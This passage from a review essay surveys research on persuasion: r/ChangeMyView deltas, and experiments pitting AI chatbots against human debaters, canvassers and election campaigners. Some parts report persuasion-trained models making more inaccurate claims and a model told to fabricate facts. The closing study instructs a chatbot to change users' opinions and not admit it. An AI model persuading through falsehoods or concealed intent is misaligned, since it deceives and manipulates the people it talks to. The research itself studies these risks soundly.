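| Using logical reasoning and evidence | Analogies, data, statistics | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | Pointing out flaws, dismissing arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | Changing the topic | −0.48 |

A positive coefficient means replies using the strategy were more likely to earn a delta. In a simple logistic regression, a coefficient of 0.86 would multiply the odds by about 2.4, and one of −0.37 would multiply them by about 0.7. But this model lets a strategy's effect depend on Llama's forecast, so the coefficients indicate direction and rough importance more reliably than exact size.

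Concession and empathy were clearly associated with changed views, and frontal refutation and deflection with unchanged ones. The abstract also lists attacks on credibility among the moves that reduce the chance of a delta, but none of the ten categories measures them separately. Questioning authority is included in "challenging arguments", which has a negative coefficient, while personal attacks are included in "emotional appeals", which has a coefficient close to zero.

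The negative coefficient for logic and evidence is weak support for the idea that evidence changes nobody's mind. A coefficient this far from zero would turn up by chance about 3% of the time, which is not very rare when testing ten strategies. Citing evidence also counts towards the credibility category, which had a slightly positive coefficient. And Freeborn and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have marked replies for mentioning evidence, whether or not they used it well.

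### Why concession might work, and why it might only seem to

Freeborn and colleagues explain the pattern with their Bayesian account of entangled beliefs, in which the effect of evidence depends on what people think of its source. If a poster gives a commenter only a 25% chance of being reliable, the commenter's argument lowers the poster's belief in the claim from 50% to 35%, as happened with the reader who distrusted the outlet reporting the gun study. With the same numbers, if the commenter first grants a fair point and this raises the chance of reliability to 60%, the argument raises the poster's belief from 50% to 56% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). On this account, the concession works by making the poster trust the commenter more, and an opening attack might do the reverse.

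The study did not measure what posters thought of commenters, so this is only one possible explanation. Commenters also chose their own strategies, rather than being assigned them at random, and could see how a poster was responding. They may have been gracious towards posters who were already wavering and blunt with those who had dismissed every previous reply. In that case, the posters' open-mindedness would explain both the concessions and the deltas.

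The researchers included Llama's forecast in the regression to help separate receptive posters from stubborn ones, but it probably helped little. Even after they rescaled it, the forecast did slightly worse than one based on the overall rate of deltas.

Awarding a delta is also a public courtesy. A poster may be happier to give one to somebody kind, and may refuse one to somebody rude who has shifted their view. Strategies could then affect who gets the credit more than they affect beliefs. The experiments by Kim and by Velez and Liu randomly varied tone, and they make it more believable that hostility weakens persuasion itself. But they did not test concession, and their findings on hostility don't cover civil refutation, so the causal evidence covers only part of the pattern.

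r/ChangeMyView is also a very unusual place to argue. Unlike someone defending a party on Twitter, its users have asked others to challenge their views and can award a badge to those who change them. Moderators enforce good faith, and polarizing political topics are under-represented. The forum does show that strangers can change each other's minds by writing online, at least when one of them has agreed in advance that this would be a good outcome.

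*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2025), which analysed four years of Twitter conversations, suggests how replies affect the tone of more typical discussions, though not what people believe. Talk about "us" and "them" tended to precede more hate and toxicity. Stating an opinion without insults, even without supporting facts, was associated with less of both and with less extreme posts. Providing facts was also associated with lower toxicity, but with *more* extreme posts. The researchers suggest that evidence may have caused a backlash among some opponents. But the facts may instead have changed who replied. If a well-supported argument leaves moderate readers with nothing to add, people with more extreme opinions will write the next tweets, and the discussion will look more extreme even though nobody's view has changed.

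### People who read and never reply

The two people in an argument may be the people it is least likely to persuade, because they have each taken a side in public and have often insulted each other. Someone reading along has done neither, and may change their mind about gun laws because of an exchange that leaves both participants' views unchanged. That change would not show up in a delta or a reply.

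In the four-week experiment by Oswald and colleagues, the political attitudes of people who stayed silent changed in much the same way as those of people who posted. On average, participants moved slightly to the left, where most of the sample already stood, and became less hostile towards the other party. They also said they were less interested in politics and knew less about the issues, perhaps because some of the other participants wrote such long and sophisticated comments.

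This could mean that reading a discussion has as much effect as joining it, or that the discussions had little effect on anyone. The experiment had no comparison group without a discussion, and attitudes could have changed anyway during a month that included the first debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The surveys measured broad outlooks such as trust and left-right position, and the groups were mostly like-minded. So the experiment doesn't show how an argument between a Democrat and a Republican over a particular piece of evidence affects a silent reader.

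The experiments on opposing evidence and on assigned sides suggest that onlookers should be easier to persuade than the people arguing. However, participants read short texts prepared by researchers, not long arguments with evidence scattered through them. People who follow political threads for pleasure are also likely to have a side already. Shea and colleagues cite research on other readers, who look through the comments under a news story for a quick summary of the issue. They may be more open, but the summary they get depends on who chose to comment.

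This reliance can mislead even a perfectly fair reader. Suppose 20 people in a forum favour a gun law and 20 oppose it, but 10 supporters comment and only 2 opponents do, because the other 18 opponents find the discussion too unpleasant. A reader who takes the comments as a sample of opinion will think supporters outnumber opponents five to one. If the reader also treats other people's opinions as evidence about whether the law works, the silence of those 18 opponents will shift the reader's belief even though no one has made a better argument.

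## How AI and human persuaders compare in conversation

A private chat with an AI lacks much of what makes online arguments hostile. Neither side has an audience to impress, and most chatbots stay polite however rude the user is. Several research teams have compared chatbots with human persuaders by randomly assigning people to talk to one or the other. The human persuaders in these experiments were also mostly civil strangers in private chats, so the comparisons mainly measure the effects of other differences between AI and human persuaders.

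### The first comparisons

For years, AI had no clear advantage over human persuaders. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarizes Huang and Wang's analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI was about as good as human communicators at changing attitudes and behaviour, but worse at changing people's intentions.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 against laypeople in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. This and similar work suggested that chatbots could be at least as persuasive as people recruited online. That is a modest standard, because few of those people have practice in changing minds.

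The method behind many later experiments comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. A chatbot then argued against that evidence in a short written exchange. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports that such conversations reduce belief even when people think the AI is a human.

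### Debaters and canvassers against the AI

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited skilled persuaders and gave them strong reasons to try. Their four experiments included 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or an AI, and the researchers did not tell them which. The AIs were leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

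The debaters chose the ten topics that everyone used, and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Except for the random laypeople, the best performers in each group could win up to £1,000. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
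| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points, and it outperformed the human persuaders on all ten topics. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

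Group averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately. The most persuasive person had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. The method pulls extreme estimates towards the group average, so it would understate an exceptional persuader's effect. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16.

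The fourth experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, by measuring donations. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The donations make it harder to argue that participants were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear, although people can easily give away a pound they have just received.

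Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the humans'. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

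### Why the AI won

Human debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly.

Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to make the human debaters more persuasive by inviting 43 of them back for eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and find out what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could have been chance.

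Limiting the AI to messages of about 55 words, sent after about 92 seconds, had a much clearer effect and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7.

The researchers think persuasion depends on how many factual claims a persuader can fit into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7.

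Besides changing the number of claims, the restriction made the AI's messages shorter and slower, which gave people more time to think of objections. The researchers can't tell from their data whether each claim persuades people a little, whether more claims improve the chance that one of them will be convincing, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

The rules of the chat also favoured fast writers, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer. The AI's lead might be smaller on r/ChangeMyView, where people can spend an evening on one comment. But typing speed doesn't fully explain the AI's performance, because even at human speed it did as well as some of the best debaters in the world after those debaters had practised against it.

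### When a list of arguments does just as well

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found no advantage for AI. The experiment, with 838 Americans, tried to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale on reducing immigration. Some chatted with GPT-4o, some chatted with a participant from the opposite side who would earn a $1 bonus for changing the other person's mind, and the rest read a list of arguments. All three groups ended up closer to the middle, with no significant differences between them.

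That doesn't establish that the three were equally effective. Each group had fewer than 300 people, and the group that talked to humans moved so little that it could have been chance. The study also had no control group, and Walter had left out everyone who started in the middle. People at the ends of a scale can only move towards the middle, so careless answers alone would have made each group look more moderate. An earlier experiment by Walter did have a control group, which talked to a neutral chatbot. In that experiment, a persuasive chatbot narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives on aid to Ukraine by 15%, and it still had an effect a month later.

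The immigration experiment also removed much of the AI's advantage over the debaters, because the AI, the human persuaders and the readers all had the same list of arguments. The AI typically used five arguments in a conversation and the humans used three, while the readers saw the whole list at once. The readers changed their views the most, which is what we would expect if people respond mainly to how much relevant information they receive. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, so the result is weak evidence of how the AI would have compared with experts.

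In the AI conversations, people who heard more arguments changed their views less, which appears to contradict the information account. Walter suggests that the extra arguments contained little that was new. But the chatbot may instead have produced more arguments because those people kept disagreeing.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that conversation added little. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on how schools should handle controversial topics. Participants received one of four treatments:

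- a single general message
- a single message tailored to their background and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the AI asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change their minds.

The first three treatments moved people by similar amounts, and most effects were between 2.5 and 4 points. The interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no clear effect. This result supports the information account, because the interviewing AI offered no new facts or arguments. It is better evidence than a correlation between claims and persuasion, because Argyle and colleagues assigned the treatments at random.

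By contrast, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Their conversations lasted nine minutes on average, whereas Argyle and colleagues say theirs took a few minutes at most. A long conversation can include many more facts than a 200-word message. In the experiments by Walter and by Argyle and colleagues, however, the written text covered much the same arguments as the chat. The most likely explanation for the mixed results is that conversation helps mainly when it delivers more information.

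### What personal details add

Personalization has so far made chatbots only slightly more persuasive, although many people worry that a chatbot will use information about someone to find an argument that person cannot resist. In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried several kinds of personalization with 76,977 British adults. They gave some models the participant's existing view on the issue and the reasons for it, and some of these models also received nine facts about the participant, such as age and party. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than 1 point.

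Argyle and colleagues could not reliably have detected an effect that small, so their failure to find one is consistent with this result. However, these experiments tested only whether it helps to know more about people beforehand. Any good conversation is already personal in another sense, because the chatbot replies to what someone has just said, and the experiments did not test whether answering people's actual objections helps.

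### More claims, less accuracy

The *Levers* study also compared styles of argument. Hackenburg and colleagues told some models to concentrate on facts and evidence, and others to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or use other techniques. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values did worse than that basic instruction.

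Across styles, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, going from 12 claims to 37, as in the experiment that slowed the AI down, would add 7.5 points, but the actual difference was 4.2. The two studies used different models and topics, so their results need not match exactly, but the smaller difference would make sense if each new claim adds less than the one before.

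When AI persuaders made more claims, they also made more mistakes. In the *Levers* study, an AI system rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the researchers told it to use information and 78% when they gave it other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower.

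Training for persuasion also reduced accuracy. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, then used it to choose what the chatbot said. For open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at first by 26.5 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

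When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of good ones. But false claims don't seem to be less persuasive either, and other researchers have since used chatbots to talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

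### Politeness changes feelings more than opinions

Commenters on r/ChangeMyView who concede points and show empathy earn more deltas, but they choose their own manner, so it may not be what persuades people. Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, varied a chatbot's manner at random. They asked 1,035 Americans about four issues, including gun regulation and aid to Ukraine, and had a chatbot argue against each person's most extreme view. One version was firm and direct, while another acknowledged the person's points, hedged its own claims and asked questions. A control group talked to a chatbot about firefighters.

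In two experiments combined, both styles of argument moderated people's views by about the same amount, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the control group. In the first experiment alone, the differences between the groups were not significant. But the gentler style made people feel warmer towards those who disagreed with them, and more willing to talk to such a person in future.

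This result weakens the case that concession and rapport make arguments more convincing, and makes it more likely that deltas partly reward courtesy. But people may care less whether an AI respects them than whether a human opponent does. The result also doesn't conflict with the experiments by Kim and by Velez and Liu, in which hostility made persuasion harder, because a firm chatbot contradicts people without insulting them.

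In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) varied both the side people argued and the chatbot's manner. The 527 participants were Democrats and Republicans. Some defended their own opinion while GPT-5.1 argued against it. Others had to argue for the opposite side while the AI defended their real opinion. A small group wrote essays instead.

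People who defended their own opinion moved further towards the other side than people who argued against their own opinion, by 0.2 standard deviations, and their feelings towards opponents improved more. One might have expected the opposite, because people assigned a side in Little and Nunnari's study persuaded themselves of it. Zhu and colleagues think the people defending their own opinion moved further because they heard the other side's case from a well-informed AI. Those playing devil's advocate had to invent that case themselves, while the AI gave them new reasons for what they already believed. About 17% of the devil's advocates didn't manage to argue against the AI at all.

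Whether the AI tried to win a debate or find common ground made no clear difference for people defending their own opinion. For people playing devil's advocate, the search for common ground improved feelings towards opponents more than the debate did. When participants returned two weeks later, those who had defended their own opinion no longer felt warmer towards the other side.

Other experiments also suggest that it is easier to change people's opinions than their feelings about opponents. In the study by Argyle and colleagues, most messages that moderated people's views did not make them respect opponents more. The exceptions were the two kinds of conversation about schools, perhaps because the AI often used tolerance as an argument there.

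### Conversations before elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on choices that partisans care about much more. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that these conversations moved people's preferences 2 to 3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's candidate. About a third of the effect remained a month later. By comparison, political advertising typically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

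The researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day, and repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each figure below compares people who talked to that candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's:

| Country | Candidate | Increase in people intending to vote for the candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
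| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

The two chatbots shifted support in opposite directions, so each one's own effect was smaller than the resulting gap in support between the two groups. Support for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with the pro-Trump one.

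In Canada, some chatbots had instructions to avoid facts and evidence. The ordinary pro-Poilievre chatbot raised his support by 7.2 points, while the version without facts raised it by only 2.5. Facts therefore mattered for Poilievre, but avoiding them made no significant difference to vote choice when chatbots argued for Carney or either Polish candidate.

The chatbots again made some inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told all of them to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai note that most of the chatbots' statements were accurate, but that in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

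### What this means for group identity

The election chatbots moved people who opposed their candidate or policy more than they moved supporters. This does not prove that people were fair-minded, because supporters were already near the end of the scale and had little room to move. But it does show that partisanship is not a complete barrier to persuasion, since the chatbots would have had almost no effect on opponents if group identity decided what people accept.

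Group identity may still weaken AI persuasion. The effects were smallest in the contest between Harris and Trump, larger in Canada and Poland, and largest in Massachusetts, where Lin and colleagues tested a ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs and found effects of more than 10 points. People may resist most when their party is at stake, which would explain this pattern. But people who weighed the evidence without bias would also move less on a topic they already knew well, and Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, while most people in Massachusetts had probably heard much less about psychedelics. These experiments can't separate the two explanations.

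The contest with the debaters used topics that the debaters expected to argue well, which were probably not the ones people care about most. Hruschka and Appel instead chose each person's most extreme view, and people still shifted their views. This result is more reassuring, although the list had only four issues and a person's most extreme view isn't necessarily the one most tied to their party.

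The results for human persuaders are just as relevant to the identity thesis. Elite debaters moved people by 8 points, and random laypeople moved them by nearly 5. So people will listen to a human who disagrees with them, at least when that person is a civil stranger in a private chat with no party label. An AI does better, but the setting probably explains much of the difference between these chats and an ordinary online argument. A debater who posted the same facts in a hostile thread, under a username that opponents recognized, might be much less persuasive.

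### Paid listeners and claims they cannot check

Participants in these experiments were paid to have a political conversation. They usually had to stay for at least two turns, and Hruschka and Appel required six messages. Researchers also removed people who made too little effort. Zhu and colleagues rejected 27% of the submissions to their first session. In the *Levers* study, people could leave after two turns without losing pay but stayed for seven on average, so the conversation must have interested many of them. Even so, people who would never sign up for such a survey may also be the hardest to persuade.

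The chatbots also faced no competition. During an election, people hear from both sides repeatedly and can ignore messages they dislike. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This may have made some more guarded, and others may have tried to be cooperative.

People can change their minds without weighing evidence well. In the contest with the debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were just as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. In Bayesian terms, people gave true and false claims roughly the same likelihood ratio.

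Participants could hardly have checked 37 claims in 14 minutes while also taking part in the conversation. Human persuaders made false claims too. Some models were more accurate than the humans and others were far less accurate, but participants had no good way to tell which kind they were talking to.

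## Whether it matters that people know the speaker is an AI

A chatbot might change a partisan's mind because its arguments are good, or because it is a chatbot. An opponent online usually has a party and a motive, and people may be less defensive when they think the speaker has neither. Contests between chatbots and human persuaders can't separate these explanations, because the chatbots and humans wrote different messages, but they do contain one hint. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down, it offered fewer facts and became about 4 points less persuasive, even though participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like.

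### Keeping the words and changing the label

*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* distinguishes three ways of comparing AI and human messages. Some researchers show people both kinds without naming the source, which tests only the messages. Others name the true source, so any difference could come from either the text or the source. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers have to show everyone the same messages and change only the source label, which is what they tell people about who or what wrote the messages.

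Early experiments often found that arguments were less persuasive when labeled as coming from an AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label, especially if the human was supposedly an expert. In another, the AI label reduced persuasiveness only slightly when the messages matched the reader's personality.

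A perfectly fair reader may also care whether the speaker is an AI. Suppose someone reads a case for a gun law and thinks a campaigner would have made it 90% of the time if the law works and 80% of the time if it doesn't. The campaigner's support has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, which raises the reader's confidence that the law works from 50% to 53%. The same case should move the reader much further if it comes from an AI the reader thinks is impartial and well informed. So people who listen more readily to an AI aren't necessarily rejecting humans out of group loyalty.

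In most of these experiments, though, the researchers had chosen which side the AI would take, so its support for a policy was no evidence for the policy, and only the content of its messages deserved any weight.

### Openness to opposing views

The best evidence that an AI label helps comes from *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025), which reports four preregistered experiments with about 2,100 participants (2,061 in the journal version). Within each experiment, everyone who held a given view read the same message against it, prepared by the researchers, and only the supposed author varied (Walsh, 2025, *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*). A supporter of vaccines, for example, read a case against vaccination.

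The first two experiments were about universal healthcare. In one, 457 people believed that the message came from either ChatGPT or another participant. In the other, 449 people believed that it came from either ChatGPT or an expert on the topic. They gave these average ratings:

| How far the source seemed to be | ChatGPT | Another participant | ChatGPT (second experiment) | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
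| Biased | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Informative | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Trying to persuade | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 6.5 |

ChatGPT did better on all three ratings in both experiments. The expert seemed more biased and keener to persuade than the ordinary participant, which is a little surprising, although different groups of people rated them. The ratings suggest only that people suspect AI of less persuasive intent than a human, whereas Tormala told Walsh that people believe it has none.

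In the third experiment, 529 people read a message about vaccination, supposedly from either Google's chatbot Bard or a social media influencer. Those who thought it came from Bard said they were more receptive to the opposing position, more willing to share the message and more interested in finding out more. In the fourth experiment, 665 people read a message about gun control, supposedly from either PaLM 2, another Google model, or an advocacy group. The AI label again increased receptiveness and willingness to share. People who saw it also felt warmer towards the other side, at 40.5 degrees on a feeling thermometer compared with 36.0. Because the experiment compared only these two groups, the AI label may have warmed people's feelings, or the advocacy group label may have cooled them.

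Lu and colleagues think the label works by making the source seem less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading. In the vaccination experiment, these three perceptions statistically accounted for the label's effects on receptiveness, sharing and interest in further information. The researchers randomly assigned only the label, so some people may have rated the source as unbiased because they liked the message for other reasons.

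Being receptive to an argument also doesn't mean changing one's mind. A supporter of vaccines could be glad to have heard the case against them, pass it on to a friend and still think it wrong. Lu and colleagues call their evidence on attitude change and animosity preliminary.

Because every message opposed the reader's view, the experiments also can't show whether the AI label made people more even-handed. Wischnewski and Krämer (2022), in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, tested articles on both sides of a dispute about gender-neutral language in Germany. A human had written them all, but half the readers believed that a news algorithm had. People trusted articles they agreed with more than articles they disagreed with. The AI byline narrowed this gap by lowering trust in the articles they agreed with, while trust in the others stayed about the same. That may make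 readers fairer, but it wouldn't help an AI persuade people who disagree with its message. The study predates ChatGPT, so its readers probably had a different kind of AI in mind.

### Belief change under different labels

Studies that measured changes in belief or policy support have mostly found that an AI label makes no difference. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They labelled the message as written by an expert AI model, labelled it as written by a human policy expert, or left it unlabelled. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label lowered the effect by 1.0 point compared with the human label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points,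 and made almost no difference compared with no label. It also didn't affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

Most participants believed the labels, including 95% of those who read that the author was an AI. The results still don't rule out that the AI label made messages modestly less persuasive, by up to almost 3 points compared with the human expert label. Older people were about 3 points less persuaded under the AI label. Gallegos and colleagues also picked policies on which few people hold firm views, so readers had little reason to see the human expert as an opponent.

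*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025) reports a similar result for false information. In two experiments with 1,223 participants, a misleading article influenced people's reasoning regardless of whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, GPT-4o argued for two rounds against beliefs that participants held. Of the 955 participants, 506 defended a conspiracy theory and 449 defended some other belief that experts reject. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", and separately varied whether the chatbot wrote in a human-like tone. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference.

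A non-significant result can mean that a study was too small, so Boissin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. A model that left out label and tone did better than one that included them by a factor of about 518,000. That figure overstates the evidence about the label alone, because the rejected model had six extra terms, for label, tone and their combinations with each other and with the type of belief. If each term contributed equally, the evidence against each would be about 9 to 1, which is still reasonable evidence that the label had no effect.

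A bigger worry is that people may not have believed the label. Only 45% of those told they were talking to an expert clearly described the expert as human, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. The results were similar when Boissin and colleagues excluded people who had detected the AI. More people also dropped out of the expert condition (47.5% versus 42.7%), but the conclusion held even when assuming that none of the dropouts had changed their minds.

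In *Artificial Influence?* (2025), Goel and colleagues added a human label with less authority. All 1,690 participants held at least one false or unsupported political belief. Those in the treatment groups talked to GPT-4o for up to five rounds, each believing it was ChatGPT, an expert or a fellow participant who disagreed with them. Certainty fell under every label, and 29% of people switched to the accurate belief. Goel (2025) reports in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* that the exceptions were two beliefs more common among Republicans, about the causes of climate change and the safety of Covid-19 vaccines.

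The expert label worked significantly better than the fellow participant label, but the ChatGPT label did not. This does not establish that the expert label worked better than the ChatGPT label, because the difference between those two could be small. The ChatGPT label also had no larger effect on people who considered AI objective and knowledgeable. This fits poorly with the account by Lu and colleagues, in which those perceptions make people receptive.

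Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that an AI was more persuasive when it was labelled as human. The final sample was 554 British and American adults with negative attitudes to Covid-19 vaccines. The model Claude Sonnet 4 argued against a conspiracy theory each person believed. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

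That difference may be an overestimate, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those given the human label. The people who remained may have been more trusting in general. If the 87 had not changed their beliefs at all, including them would have reduced the average fall under the human label from 13 points to about 9, only 2 points more than under the AI label. If they had responded like the people who knew they were talking to an AI, the difference would have been about 4 points.

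### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in several respects at once:

| Study | Format | Human label | Outcome | Result for the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | One message | Influencer or advocacy group | Receptiveness and willingness to share | Better |
| Gallegos and colleagues | One message | Policy expert | Policy support and willingness to share | No clear difference |
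| Boissin and colleagues | Dialogue | "Expert" | Confidence in a belief | No clear difference |
| *Artificial Influence?* | Dialogue | Disagreeing participant or expert | Certainty about a belief | No better than the disagreeing participant |
| Ballot and colleagues | Dialogue | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | Confidence in a belief | Worse |

People may rely on the label more when they read a single message than when they can raise objections and see how the speaker answers them. This would explain why Lu and colleagues found an effect and Boissin and colleagues did not. But Gallegos and colleagues also used a single message, and their label made no difference.

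The outcome each study measured explains more. Apart from the preliminary evidence from Lu and colleagues, none of these studies found that an AI label made people change their beliefs more. It is quite plausible that people enjoy hearing the other side from a machine but weigh its arguments much as they would a person's. However, Gallegos and colleagues also asked about sharing and found no sign there of the advantage that Lu and colleagues reported.

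The two studies of single messages compared the AI label with different kinds of human source. An influencer who writes about vaccines or an advocacy group that writes about guns has an obvious agenda, while a policy expert on student athletes does not. The AI label may therefore help mainly because it replaces a human source people distrust. The perception ratings fit this explanation only partly, since participants also thought the healthcare expert more biased than ChatGPT. The disagreeing participant in *Artificial Influence?* is a more serious difficulty, because messages attributed to this opponent still did no worse than those attributed to ChatGPT. But a stranger in a survey who disagrees is a mild opponent, with no known party and nothing to gain.

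None of the dialogue studies used a label that would test the idea properly, such as an activist from the other party. In an interview with Dolan (2025, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*), Boissin cautions that the null result doesn't mean source effects never matter. The team plans to present the AI as an adversarial or untrustworthy source.

Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues. People may be warier of AI on matters of health, and they may have become warier of chatbots in general. Health can't be the whole explanation, because participants in Lu and colleagues' vaccination experiment preferred the AI, although the alternative was an influencer. A change over time is plausible but hard to check because the studies also differ in their samples and labels. Tone may also explain the difference. To make the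 deception credible, Ballot and colleagues had the model rewrite its messages in a more human style under both labels. This made the messages less polite, and people may expect better manners from a chatbot. However, Boissin and colleagues varied tone separately and saw no such effect.

### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

If people listen to an AI partly because they think it isn't trying to persuade them, telling them that it is should make it less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, on behalf of what the researchers described as a campaign promoting the policy. A third saw no label, and a third saw a prominent notice that they were talking to an AI. The rest saw the same notice, a warning that the chatbot had instructions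 to change their opinion and not to admit it, and the instructions themselves.

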